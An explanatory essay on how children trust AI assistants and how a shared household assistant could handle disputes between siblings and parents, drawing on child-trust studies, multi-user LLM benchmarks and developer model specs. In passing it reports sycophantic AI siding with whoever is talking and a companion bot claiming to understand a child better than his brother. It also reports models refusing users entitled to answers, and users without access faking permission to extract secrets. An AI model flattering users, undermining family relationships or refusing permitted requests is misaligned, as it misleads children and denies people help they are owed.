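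Seven questions were about facts, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as the child's first word. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. Scores for each set ran from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to 7, for a child who always chose the AI. The brackets show roughly how many of the seven questions the average child took to the AI.

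| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 (4.6 of 7) | 2.09 (4.5 of 7) |
| Other people | 2.74 (4.9 of 7) | 2.83 (4.9 of 7) |
| The child's own life | −2.60 (2.2 of 7) | −4.26 (1.4 of 7) |

The preference for the AI was fairly mild, since the average child still took about two of the seven questions about other people to a parent. Surprisingly, children treated those questions much like questions about the moon, and the small difference between the two sets was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected children to prefer the AI for facts and parents for questions about the child's own life, but had made no prediction about questions about other people.

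Children can evidently know that an AI makes mistakes and still prefer to ask it. 82% of the children said the AI could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% of the six-year-olds. Yet 51% said the AI knew the most about things, while 23% said their parents did and the rest said both knew the same amount. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds chose the parent.

One six-year-old explained a mistake by saying, "Yes, he just lied." A child who thinks this way might take a ruling he dislikes as a sign that the speaker is against him.

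Astor and colleagues list several limits. They tested one AI system in one Swedish university city, and the novelty of the AI may have attracted some children. Each child had chatted with it for about five minutes beforehand, and it had access to the child's name and interests. The two age groups took part in separate waves, so a difference between them may not be due to age. The researchers didn't ask the children why they chose as they did, so it is unclear whether they thought the AI was more objective or just more fun.

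### What that predicts about the tablet

A quarrel between siblings usually mixes the three kinds of question. "Did Maya have the tablet after school?" is about the children's own lives, and the experiment suggests that both children would rather ask a parent. One child in the experiment said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Leo might well ask the speaker "Why won't she let me have it?", which is about another person.

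That child's mother knew more partly because the AI had no way to find out a baby's first word. An assistant that records who had the tablet would have some of the family's history, and children might start asking it questions they now save for their parents.

The experiment doesn't show what happens after a child hears the answer. Nobody in it wanted a particular answer, whereas Leo wants to hear that the tablet is his and may ask whoever seems most likely to say so. The parent and the AI also never contradicted each other, because only one of them answered each question. The children also chose their own source. If Leo asks the speaker for a ruling, Maya hasn't chosen that source, and Leo's trust in it doesn't give her a reason to accept what it says.

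Children's preference for machines on factual questions is better established. According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), research by Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman found that by age seven, children often prefer technology to friends, teachers and other adults as a source of facts. They also preferred it for predictions about the future, which no device can look up. Children who trust a device to predict the future might also trust it to say who knocked over a tower when nobody was watching.

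Chatbots differ somewhat from smart speakers and search engines, though. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard called it an open question whether children extend the same preference to AI, and asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 about it.

### After the robot gets it wrong

How much young children trust a machine depends on what it does. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play a word game over Zoom. Each child's partner, shown on recorded video, was either a small humanoid robot called Nao or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner guessed the name of a strange object, and the child then picked one of three made-up words. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

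In the first round, about 61% of the children followed their partner's guess, whether the partner was the robot or the woman, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most children also followed their partner in the round after the partner's first mistake. Their trust fell sharply after the second mistake, and by the last round no more than a quarter of the children in any group followed their partner.

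The older children were more sceptical throughout. Flanagan and colleagues also gave the game to 168 adults. Once the mistakes began, the share of rounds in which people followed their partner fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. Leo might therefore give up on an unreliable speaker sooner than his father would.

The partner's reaction to its own mistakes also mattered. Some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some added "I am so sorry", and some gloated about having given the wrong answer. The older children were more willing to keep following a robot that apologised than a woman who did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children expect people to say sorry out of politeness but may take it as sincere from a machine. After apologising, the robot got the next answer wrong too, so the children who kept following it were worse off.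 Children could likewise keep following a polite assistant after several bad rulings.

These results come from about ten minutes of play, mostly with children from well-off, highly educated families. The researchers also hadn't planned the main analyses in advance, which makes the finding about apologies in particular less certain.

A more important difference between a quarrel and the game is feedback. After every round of the game, a green or red arrow on the screen showed the children whether their partner had been right, and their healthy scepticism depended on this. A ruling on who knocked over a tower rarely comes with such feedback. If Maya is sure that the speaker got it wrong and Leo is just as sure that it got it right, neither can prove it.

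Parents can provide some feedback themselves by letting the children ask the speaker something about the family that both children already know, such as who had the tablet yesterday, and seeing whether it admits that it doesn't know or makes something up. A couple of obvious mistakes may teach a six-year-old more than a warning that AI can be wrong, which most of the Swedish children already understood. The children might conclude that the speaker is wrong about everything, but that isn't a bad rule to follow when they want it to decide who is to blame.

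Children sometimes blame themselves for a machine's mistakes. When the researchers asked why the partner had started giving wrong answers, the children's explanations included that it was broken, that it was trying to trick them, and that they had pressed the wrong button. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center likewise reports that children often hold the user, rather than the system, responsible for what happens to information online. If an assistant mishears Maya and rules against her, she may decide that she explained her side badly.

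### Younger children and contradictory answers

Preschoolers seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a robot's. Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* describes an experiment by Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin with 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child watched either a Nao robot or a woman name familiar objects, some correctly and some incorrectly, then decided whether to accept the same informant's names for unfamiliar ones.

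Li and Yow found that children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate woman. Older children, those above about four and a half, distrusted both when they had been wrong. Younger children trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate woman, perhaps because she was a person. The data were collected in 2017 and 2018, and children who have grown up with talking machines may respond differently.

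In a quarrel, a child is likely to hear the assistant and a person say opposite things. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports an experiment in which three- to six-year-olds faced this kind of conflict and were more likely to trust the robot. If the speaker and Maya disagree about the rules of a game, a four-year-old may therefore believe the speaker even when Maya is right. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Singapore result, since each child there heard from only one informant.

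### Sounding sure

Children also judge speakers by how confident they sound, and this changes with age. The University of Montana's *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (2026) describes research with human speakers in which younger children tended to trust those who sounded confident. By about eight, children took hesitation over a moral dilemma as a sign of careful thought.

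Maya and Leo are on opposite sides of that age. If the assistant says "I can't tell who is right," Maya may think it is being sensible, while Leo may think it doesn't know much. A firm "It's Leo's turn" would probably persuade him more, even though the assistant has no better grounds for saying it. It would be wrong to fake confidence to hold a six-year-old's attention, but the assistant can sound sure about something true, such as "I wasn't there when the tower fell, so I don't know who did it."

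Older children can also find it hard to question an answer given in a confident tone. In *EU Kids Online*, an Il Sole 24 Ore article on a survey of Italian children, 17-year-old Francis says that AI puts things so convincingly that it would be very difficult to spot a mistake, and that it very rarely contradicts you. This is especially unhelpful in a quarrel, because an assistant that confidently agrees with Leo gives him the answer he wanted and a reason to believe it.

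### A chatbot that talks like a friend

An assistant can also gain influence by seeming to care. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short chats to 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. In both chats, a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how that felt.

One chatbot talked like a friend, saying that it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there. The other was kind but plainly artificial. It pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings and talked about what many students find helpful.

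Among the 253 children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot and 14% the plain one. Parents choosing for their child also leaned towards the friend, but less strongly (53% against 29%). The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Children's rating | Friend-like | Plainly artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Like a human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
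| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two styles equally helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference was slightly larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. The researchers also do not list trust among the effects that held up when they adjusted for factors such as how often a child used ChatGPT. The clearest result is that the friendly style made children feel closer to the chatbot.

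The chats also differed in how they treated the absent classmates, which matters for quarrels. The plain chatbot gave the classmates the benefit of the doubt, saying that groups sometimes overlook good ideas without meaning to. The friend-like one never offered an innocent explanation for their behaviour, and said it hated what had happened. So the children may have liked the friend-like chatbot partly because it took their side. If the researchers had also written a warm chatbot that stood up for the classmates, they could have separated the effect of warmth from the effect of taking sides.

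Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more stress and anxiety, and their parents reported worse family relationships. On a scale where the average is 50, their family relationships scored about 47, compared with 52 for children who preferred the plain chatbot. The study can't show whether the preference or these problems came first, and the children only read the chats rather than taking part in them. Still, the children most drawn to a chatbot that takes their side may be those who already feel unsupported at home.

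In Axios' *AI companions* (2025), Pilyoung Kim, who led the research, warns about an AI that tells a child, "I understand better than your brother". She thinks such lines suggest to children that a machine can be better than a human relationship. An assistant that said this during a quarrel would be worse than a biased judge, because the child might stop wanting to make up.

A claim to have feelings may persuade younger children less. *The Minds That Matter* compared children's trust in a robot that could think with trust in one that could feel. From about seven and a half, children preferred the thinking robot for facts. For a social task, where feelings might seem useful, they chose the two equally often.

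### One speaker, two opinions of it

Two children in the same house may disagree about what the speaker is. Garg and Sengupta (2020) interviewed 18 American families for *He Is Just Like Me* and collected their Google Home records, which covered 34 adults and 25 children. Most of the families had owned a speaker for at least six months, long enough for the novelty to wear off.

Adults mainly used the speaker to play music and control things around the house. Children mostly made small talk with it, told it how they felt, and tried to understand it as a person. The five- to seven-year-olds thought it had human qualities and became attached to it. Older children treated it as a machine and invented ways to test its intelligence.

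Seven of the 18 families had two children, and in five of those, one child was between five and seven and the other was older. Maya and Leo are such a pair. Leo may think of the speaker as something like a family member whose opinion counts, while Maya thinks of it as a gadget she can catch making mistakes. If it rules for Leo, he could feel backed up by a friend, and Maya could point out that it also gets her name wrong. If it rules against him, he may be hurt in a way that she wouldn't be.

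The families described everyday use, and the findings about age come from small groups. Other research that Garg and Sengupta review is less clear. In one diary study, most participants, including children, did not treat their devices as people. All this work came before speakers could hold a real conversation, an ability that would presumably make it easier for a young child to see one as a person.

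The difference between the children gives parents a reason to agree on the speaker's role before a quarrel starts. They could tell both children that the speaker can look up rules and keep time but isn't in charge of anyone. Maya probably knows this already, but Leo may need to hear it more than once, preferably not right after he has won.

### Coming to rely on it

A child who trusts an assistant's advice may start asking for it before trying anything else. Many children seem ready to act on what a chatbot tells them. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go to for millions of children* describes a survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17. According to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*, 23% of those who used chatbots had asked for advice, on anything from everyday questions to mental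 health. Forty per cent said they had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, rising to 50% among vulnerable children.

Children may have no concerns about advice and still not follow it, and most of the children who used chatbots had not asked for any. A much larger survey suggests that children seldom replace people with chatbots when something is seriously wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England had used a chatbot for mental health support. Nearly all of the students who had done so were also getting help from friends, family or professionals.

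But a squabble over a tablet is much less serious than a mental health problem, so children may be more willing to leave it to a machine. They are also supposed to practise settling disputes on problems like this. If Leo asks the speaker every time, he may never find out that Maya would have let him have the tablet if she could choose the film.

The experiments on sycophancy give some reason to expect this. When the AI agreed with people about a conflict, they were less willing to repair the relationship and more inclined to ask the AI again. Those people were adults, and children also have less choice about contact with a brother or sister they live with. Living together might protect siblings from drifting apart, or it might just give them more quarrels to take to the assistant.

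There is little direct evidence on how much weight children give to an assistant's word. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes data on what happens when children form relationships with AI as scarce. Until there is more, parents can watch when a child turns to the assistant during a dispute. A child who asks it after failing to agree with a sister is using it for help, but one who asks it before saying anything to her has started to rely on it. The assistant could respond to the second child by asking, "Have you told your sister what you want?"

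### Would a machine's ruling seem fairer?

None of these experiments tested whether children accept a machine's decision as fairer than a person's. The children chose whom to ask, learned made-up words or rated a conversation, and none had to give up a toy because a robot decided against them.

The existing evidence is mixed. Children who prefer a coin flip to a person's choice might welcome a smart speaker's decision because it doesn't favour either child. But they could watch the coin land, and they can't see how a smart speaker decides. Five-year-olds also complain when nobody asks them before deciding, so Maya may object if the speaker has heard only from Leo.

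Researchers could test how much weight children give to an assistant's word by having pairs of siblings compete for a turn with a toy. A smart speaker, a stranger or the children's own parent would then give the same ruling in the same words. Half the pairs would explain their sides first, to test whether being heard matters more than who judges. The researchers would need to ask the losing child whether the ruling was fair, because the winner will probably say it was, whoever the judge is. They should also leave the room and see whether the loser hands over the toy.

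## Whose wishes count when a parent is part of the dispute

If Leo thinks his bedtime is unfair, telling him to ask his dad sends him back to the person who set it. The same advice fails when Mum has said yes and Dad has said no, because each parent has already taken a side. It also fails when Maya complains that their father always favours Leo.

The assistant may not be neutral either. It may run on the father's account and follow settings he chose, but Leo is talking to it, and language models tend to agree with whoever is talking. AI researchers use "principal" for a person whose instructions and interests an AI is meant to serve. A family's smart speaker has several principals, who often want different things.

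### Adding up what everyone wants

Developers mostly train language models as if each had only one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the training data usually put every instruction into a single "user" role, and that training then rewards answers with a single score. A model trained this way has no built-in means of representing Leo and his father as two people with different claims. In April 2026, the researchers wrote the problem of serving several people as a formula:

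maximise Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), where a is in F(Cₛ, Π)

The assistant adds up how good each action the rules permit would be for everybody and picks the one with the highest total. The examples in the table come from a family in which Ana and her brother Ben want to watch different shows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | An action the assistant could take | Playing Ana's show |
| Uᵢ | Utility, or how well the action serves person i | 10 points for Ana |
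| wᵢ | How much person i's utility counts (zero or more) | 1 for each child |
| Σᵢ | Add up the results for everyone | Ana's points plus Ben's |
| Cᵢ | What the assistant knows about person i privately | Ben finds Ana's show scary |
| pᵢ | Person i's role and authority | Parent or child |
| Cₛ | Information that everyone shares | Tonight's programmes |
| Π | The rules on whose instructions come first and who may learn what | "No television before homework" |
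| F | The actions those rules permit | Anything but television, for now |

Π contains two kinds of rules. Precedence rules stop the assistant from granting a request that conflicts with one from someone with more authority. Privacy rules stop it from telling people things they aren't allowed to know. Both apply before the assistant adds anything up, so a high total can't justify breaking them.

The weights come from outside the formula, so a family, or the company that made the speaker, has to make the most contentious decision, which is how much each person counts.

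### Ana, Ben and the television

Suppose there is time for one show each evening. Ana's favourite is worth 10 points to her and 2 to Ben. Ben's favourite is worth 8 to him and 3 to Ana.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's show | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Ben's show | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Alternating, average per night | 6.5 | 5 | 11.5 |

With equal weights, Ana's show wins by 12 to 11, and it will win every night if the children's tastes stay the same. Ben then gets 2 points a night because his show fell one point short, and the sum doesn't account for how often he has already lost.

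Alternating lowers the total by half a point a night but more than doubles what Ben gets. Most parents would probably think that was worth it. An assistant that only maximises the total would not alternate, unless somebody had told it to take into account how the points are shared.

Changing the weights doesn't help much, because a small change switches which child loses every night. If Ben's points count 1.2 times as much as Ana's, his show wins every night by 12.6 to 12.4.

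Each way of choosing relies on different assumptions:

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total, equal weights | Ana's show every night | A point means the same to both children, and it doesn't matter who gets it |
| Highest total, Ben counts for 1.2 | Ben's show every night | There is a good reason to count Ben more |
| Best single choice for whoever does worse | Ben's show every night, since Ana's 3 beats Ben's 2 | The size of Ana's loss doesn't matter |
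| Alternating | Each show every other night | The children have equal claims, and no night matters more than another |
| A parent's rule | No television until homework is done | The parent may decide this, and the assistant knows whether the homework is done |

A strict rota also prevents sensible swaps, such as Ana and Ben trading nights when the last episode of her show falls on his.

### When the children exaggerate

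Ben can win by claiming his show is worth 10 points to him instead of 8, which raises its total to 13. If there is no top score, Ana can reply that hers is worth 50, and they can both keep raising their scores indefinitely.

A limit of 10 points doesn't solve this. Ana is already at the limit, but she can say that Ben's show is worth nothing to her. That cuts its total to 10, and hers leads again with 12. Ben can then say the same about her show, which leaves both totals at 10. The scores no longer help the assistant choose, and both children have learned that lying to it can help them get the show they want.

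The scores can also mislead when nobody is lying. A six-year-old may sincerely call every cartoon the best thing ever. If the assistant judges how much each child cares by how they talk, it will favour the more dramatic child. Yang and colleagues warn that models without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever words a request most assertively.

Taking turns avoids the problem because it uses no scores. A child can't change the result of a parent's homework rule by exaggerating either, but can still say the homework is finished when it isn't.

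### A parent's rule is more than a strong wish

An assistant could count Ana and Ben's mother as a third person in the dispute. If leaving the television off is worth 10 points to her and nothing to the children, and she gets nothing from either show, then leaving it off totals 10 points and Ana's show still totals 12. The assistant would therefore choose Ana's show, even though their mother wants the television off.

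Doubling the weight given to the mother's wishes raises her total to 20, and she wins. But if a cousin comes to stay who would enjoy Ana's show by 9 points, the show's total rises to 21 and she loses again. Parents who make a rule don't usually mean that it lapses when enough children object. If her instruction is a precedence rule, it removes both shows from the permitted actions before any points are added, so the number of children who want to watch doesn't affect the result.

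Once the homework is done, the children can watch either show again. The mother's authority has settled her dispute with them, but her rule doesn't cover which show to watch, so the children still disagree about that.

Precedence fails in a different way when Mum has said yes to a film and Dad has said no. If the parents have equal authority, neither instruction takes priority. The assistant could rank one parent above the other, but few families would want it to.

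### How well models serve several people at once

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on simulated groups of coworkers. In one test, the model received conflicting instructions and had to accept the right ones and refuse the rest. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asked to carry on and write about it on a personal blog. In another test, the model had to guard information, such as salaries, that only some people were allowed to see. Some of the people without access pretended to have permission or put pressure on the model.

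The table shows six of the models. All scores are out of 100, and the last column shows how often people who did have permission got what they asked for.

| Model | Choosing the right instructions | Keeping information private | Helping people with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
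| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 |

The best models were good at working out whose instructions to follow but worse at carrying them out when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when everyone's requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 86% to 62%.

Some models kept secrets mainly by being unhelpful. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing, but it also refused many people who were entitled to an answer. Others got worse at protecting secrets as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. That decline matters at home, where Leo might ask ten times what Maya said about his birthday present.

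A third test, on scheduling meetings, suggests that much of the difficulty lies in keeping track of separate people. When a single organiser answered for everybody, with the same people and constraints, the four retested models succeeded more often, by 15 to 32 percentage points. One older model said that everyone had agreed on a time just after one participant had called it impossible. An assistant that made this mistake with children would tell Leo that he had agreed to a deal he had refused.

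Families also sometimes give authority to their youngest members, as in "Leo's in charge of the film tonight." Yang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by giving interns and other junior staff the highest authority. Three of the four models followed the stated order about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, so it was probably relying partly on job titles.

These results are only a rough guide to homes. The simulated people were office workers aged 22 to 65, and the model could see who had sent each message and how much authority they had. A smart speaker in a kitchen first has to identify who is talking. Yang and colleagues say their fixed ranking is a test setting, not a recommendation. They think authority should come from explicit rules that people can check, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

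### A system that ranks its users

One response to these failures is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, decide whose wishes take priority. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, June 2026) describes such a system. The software first records what each person may see. It then treats the essential goals of the highest-ranked users as binding and gives everyone else's wishes less weight. The model writes each person's reply separately, and a final check blocks any reply containing information that its recipient may not see.

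In tests with four models, the system leaked no protected information. It also obeyed the highest-ranking people more often. With one GPT model, it followed 78% of their instructions in conflicts, compared with 31% for the model in the standard set-up.

Lower-ranked users fared much worse. Averaged over all the users in a conflict, the system met only about 14% to 18% of what each person had asked for. The standard set-up did no better by this measure. The scores are low largely because the test requires the assistant to refuse requests that clash with a superior's. The lowest-ranked person in an office may change from month to month, but in a family it would nearly always be the children.

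Still, the approach suits a rule such as "no television before homework". If software outside the model enforces the rule, Leo can't get round it by repeating "But it's not fair!" The software can also have the model offer an alternative, such as an audiobook, when it refuses.

The privacy check would work less well at home because it searches replies for protected words and phrases that somebody listed in advance. Few families could list everything Maya wouldn't want repeated to her brother.

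The system also cannot settle a disagreement between two parents of equal rank. It has to meet the essential goals of everyone at the top rank, and if one parent's goal is to watch a film tonight and the other's is to have no film, no action meets both.

### "The AI only listened to my dad"

Ranking users by authority may also lead more children to complain, as some already do, that the AI ignores them. For *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) interviewed people about what goes wrong when a household shares an AI. One child had wanted to help plan a family film night, but "the AI only listened to my dad and ignored my ideas". An adult said it always answered his wife first. An older person didn't know why it had helped a grandson with a game before dealing with a medication reminder.

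One child's remark isn't enough to show that assistants favour fathers. This father may have spoken more clearly, spoken last or owned the account, but neither the child nor the older person could tell which. An assistant could reduce the suspicion of favouritism by giving its reason, for instance "Your dad set a limit of one film, so I'm asking each of you for one idea."

Chandra and Navneet also built their own shared assistant after a workshop with 12 people. The three children in the workshop, aged 8 to 12, stressed fair turn-taking. The researchers report that the shared assistant handled conflicts more fairly than a set of separate assistants, but their paper gives the scores as 90% against 85% in one place and 82% against 61% in another. The interviews are therefore more useful than the measurements.

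Research on families with smart speakers shows that the devices can shift power toward children as well as parents. *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?* (Mascheroni, 2024) followed 20 families in and around Milan, each with a child aged eight or younger. Nine of the families owned and used a speaker. It let young children get songs and stories without asking anyone, and some used this against their parents. One five-year-old kept stopping his mother's music. Another mother put the speaker in a drawer after what she called "a continuous war" over songs.

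Between the parents, the speaker mostly reinforced the existing arrangement. Fathers tended to manage the accounts and the connected lights. One mother felt that Alexa always took her husband's side and joked that it probably hated her. She described a machine that didn't understand her, but she experienced this as bias. If a company gave the most authority to whoever set up the device, the father would often get it without the family having decided that he should.

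According to Mascheroni, some parents in the *Parenting with Alexa* study used the speaker as a neutral third party when the family had to decide something. Others used it more deceptively, such as by setting an alarm so that the speaker seemed to decide bedtime. This may avoid an argument, but it gives the child a good reason to take the next complaint about bedtime to the speaker. If the child does, the assistant should say that the rule is the parent's.

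*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covered 117 papers and similarly concluded that voice assistants mostly fit into a household's existing hierarchy. But they can make a bad power imbalance worse, especially when the people who use a device don't control it. Children almost never control the devices they use. Of the papers that recruited participants, 94% studied only or mostly people in North America and Europe.

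The effects of newer assistants on families are less clear. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies of language models in family learning and found limited evidence on how families negotiate authority and rules.

### Authority and the right to be heard

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that parents' power over their children comes from their duty to look after them until they can reason for themselves. Much of the modern case for parental authority is similar. Parents know the child, are responsible for what happens and have to make one household work for several people. A child's bedtime may depend on when a parent starts work and on how the child behaves after a late night. If the child stays up later because an assistant called the bedtime unfair, a parent has to get the child out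 of bed the next morning.

But children also have a right to be heard. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in matters that affect them, and requires that those views get due weight according to the child's age and maturity. It also requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding their children. The convention binds governments, not parents or household AI, and the United States hasn't ratified it. Some national laws apply to parents directly. Germany's civil code, for example, requires them to discuss questions about a child's care with the child, as far as the child's development allows, and to try to reach agreement.

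These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a child can have a right to be heard without having the final say. The assistant can leave the decision with Leo's father and still help Leo make his case. It might say, "Your dad chose your bedtime, so I can't change it. What time would you like, and why?" Answering may help Leo realize that he only wants an extra half hour on Fridays.

Facts can help Leo, but they rarely settle the dispute. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommends 9 to 12 hours of sleep for children aged 6 to 12. If Leo gets up at seven, a bedtime of eight gives him up to 11 hours and a bedtime of nine up to 10. Both are in the range, so the recommendation doesn't show that either Leo or his father is wrong.

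When Mum has said yes and Dad has said no, the assistant shouldn't act on whichever answer the child prefers. It can say that the parents need to decide together, and something like a film can wait until they have. If waiting would amount to a no, as when a party starts in ten minutes, it makes sense to get both parents on the phone. If the parents live apart, the assistant should normally follow the rules of the home it is in. In two of the separated families that Mascheroni interviewed, only the father's home had a speaker.

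A complaint about favouritism needs the most care. The assistant has heard only from Maya, and even siblings in their teens often disagree about which of them a parent favours. Agreeing with her could damage her trust in her father, and telling her that he loves them both equally would be a guess. The assistant could ask what happened today that felt unfair, and help her tell him or another adult she trusts. If she describes cruelty or violence, the assistant shouldn't suggest that she talk to him about it.

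The two views lead to different answers when a parent doesn't want the child to have a say. A father could tell the assistant to answer every complaint with "Your parents know best." He is entitled to have his bedtime rule followed. But the assistant doesn't know that the rule is fair, so it shouldn't tell Leo that the rule is fair, no matter who asks it to.

### What developers' rules say

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these mostly assume a single user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. Its fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of the developer who built the product, and those of the user. Default guidelines, which a user can override, come last. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

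This works well for one person who changes their mind. On a shared speaker, Leo's father could say "No more cartoons," Leo could say "Play cartoons," and Leo would win because he spoke last. A company can prevent this by ranking a parent's settings above anything a child says, and the rules also allow OpenAI to vary the model's behaviour with a user's age. Neither measure helps when both parents speak to the device as ordinary users and disagree.

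The same document covers people other than the user in general terms. OpenAI wants to prevent serious harm to "users or others", and it cites inaccurate, damaging information about a person as an example of a mistake to avoid. That would count against telling Maya, based only on her account, that her father has a favourite.

The most specific rules for minors are in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) and apply to users aged 13 to 17. They tell the model to put safety first, encourage offline relationships, and treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults. The model should take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. By default, OpenAI doesn't let parents see their teenagers' conversations, so a 15-year-old can complain about a curfew with some privacy. The rules don't cover Maya and Leo, who are too young. OpenAI says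 the rules describe what it intends, and that its models don't yet follow them fully.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to describing a family. It lets a company that builds a product on Claude give different users authority over different matters. Under it, Claude should also consider people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. An assistant that followed this approach could help Leo argue for a later bedtime without being unfair to his father.

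Giving people authority over particular matters would suit most homes better than a single ranking of family members. Parents could tell the speaker that they decide bedtimes together, that either of them can turn off the television, and that the children choose the film. Leo could then choose the film on Friday night and still have to keep to the bedtime his parents set.
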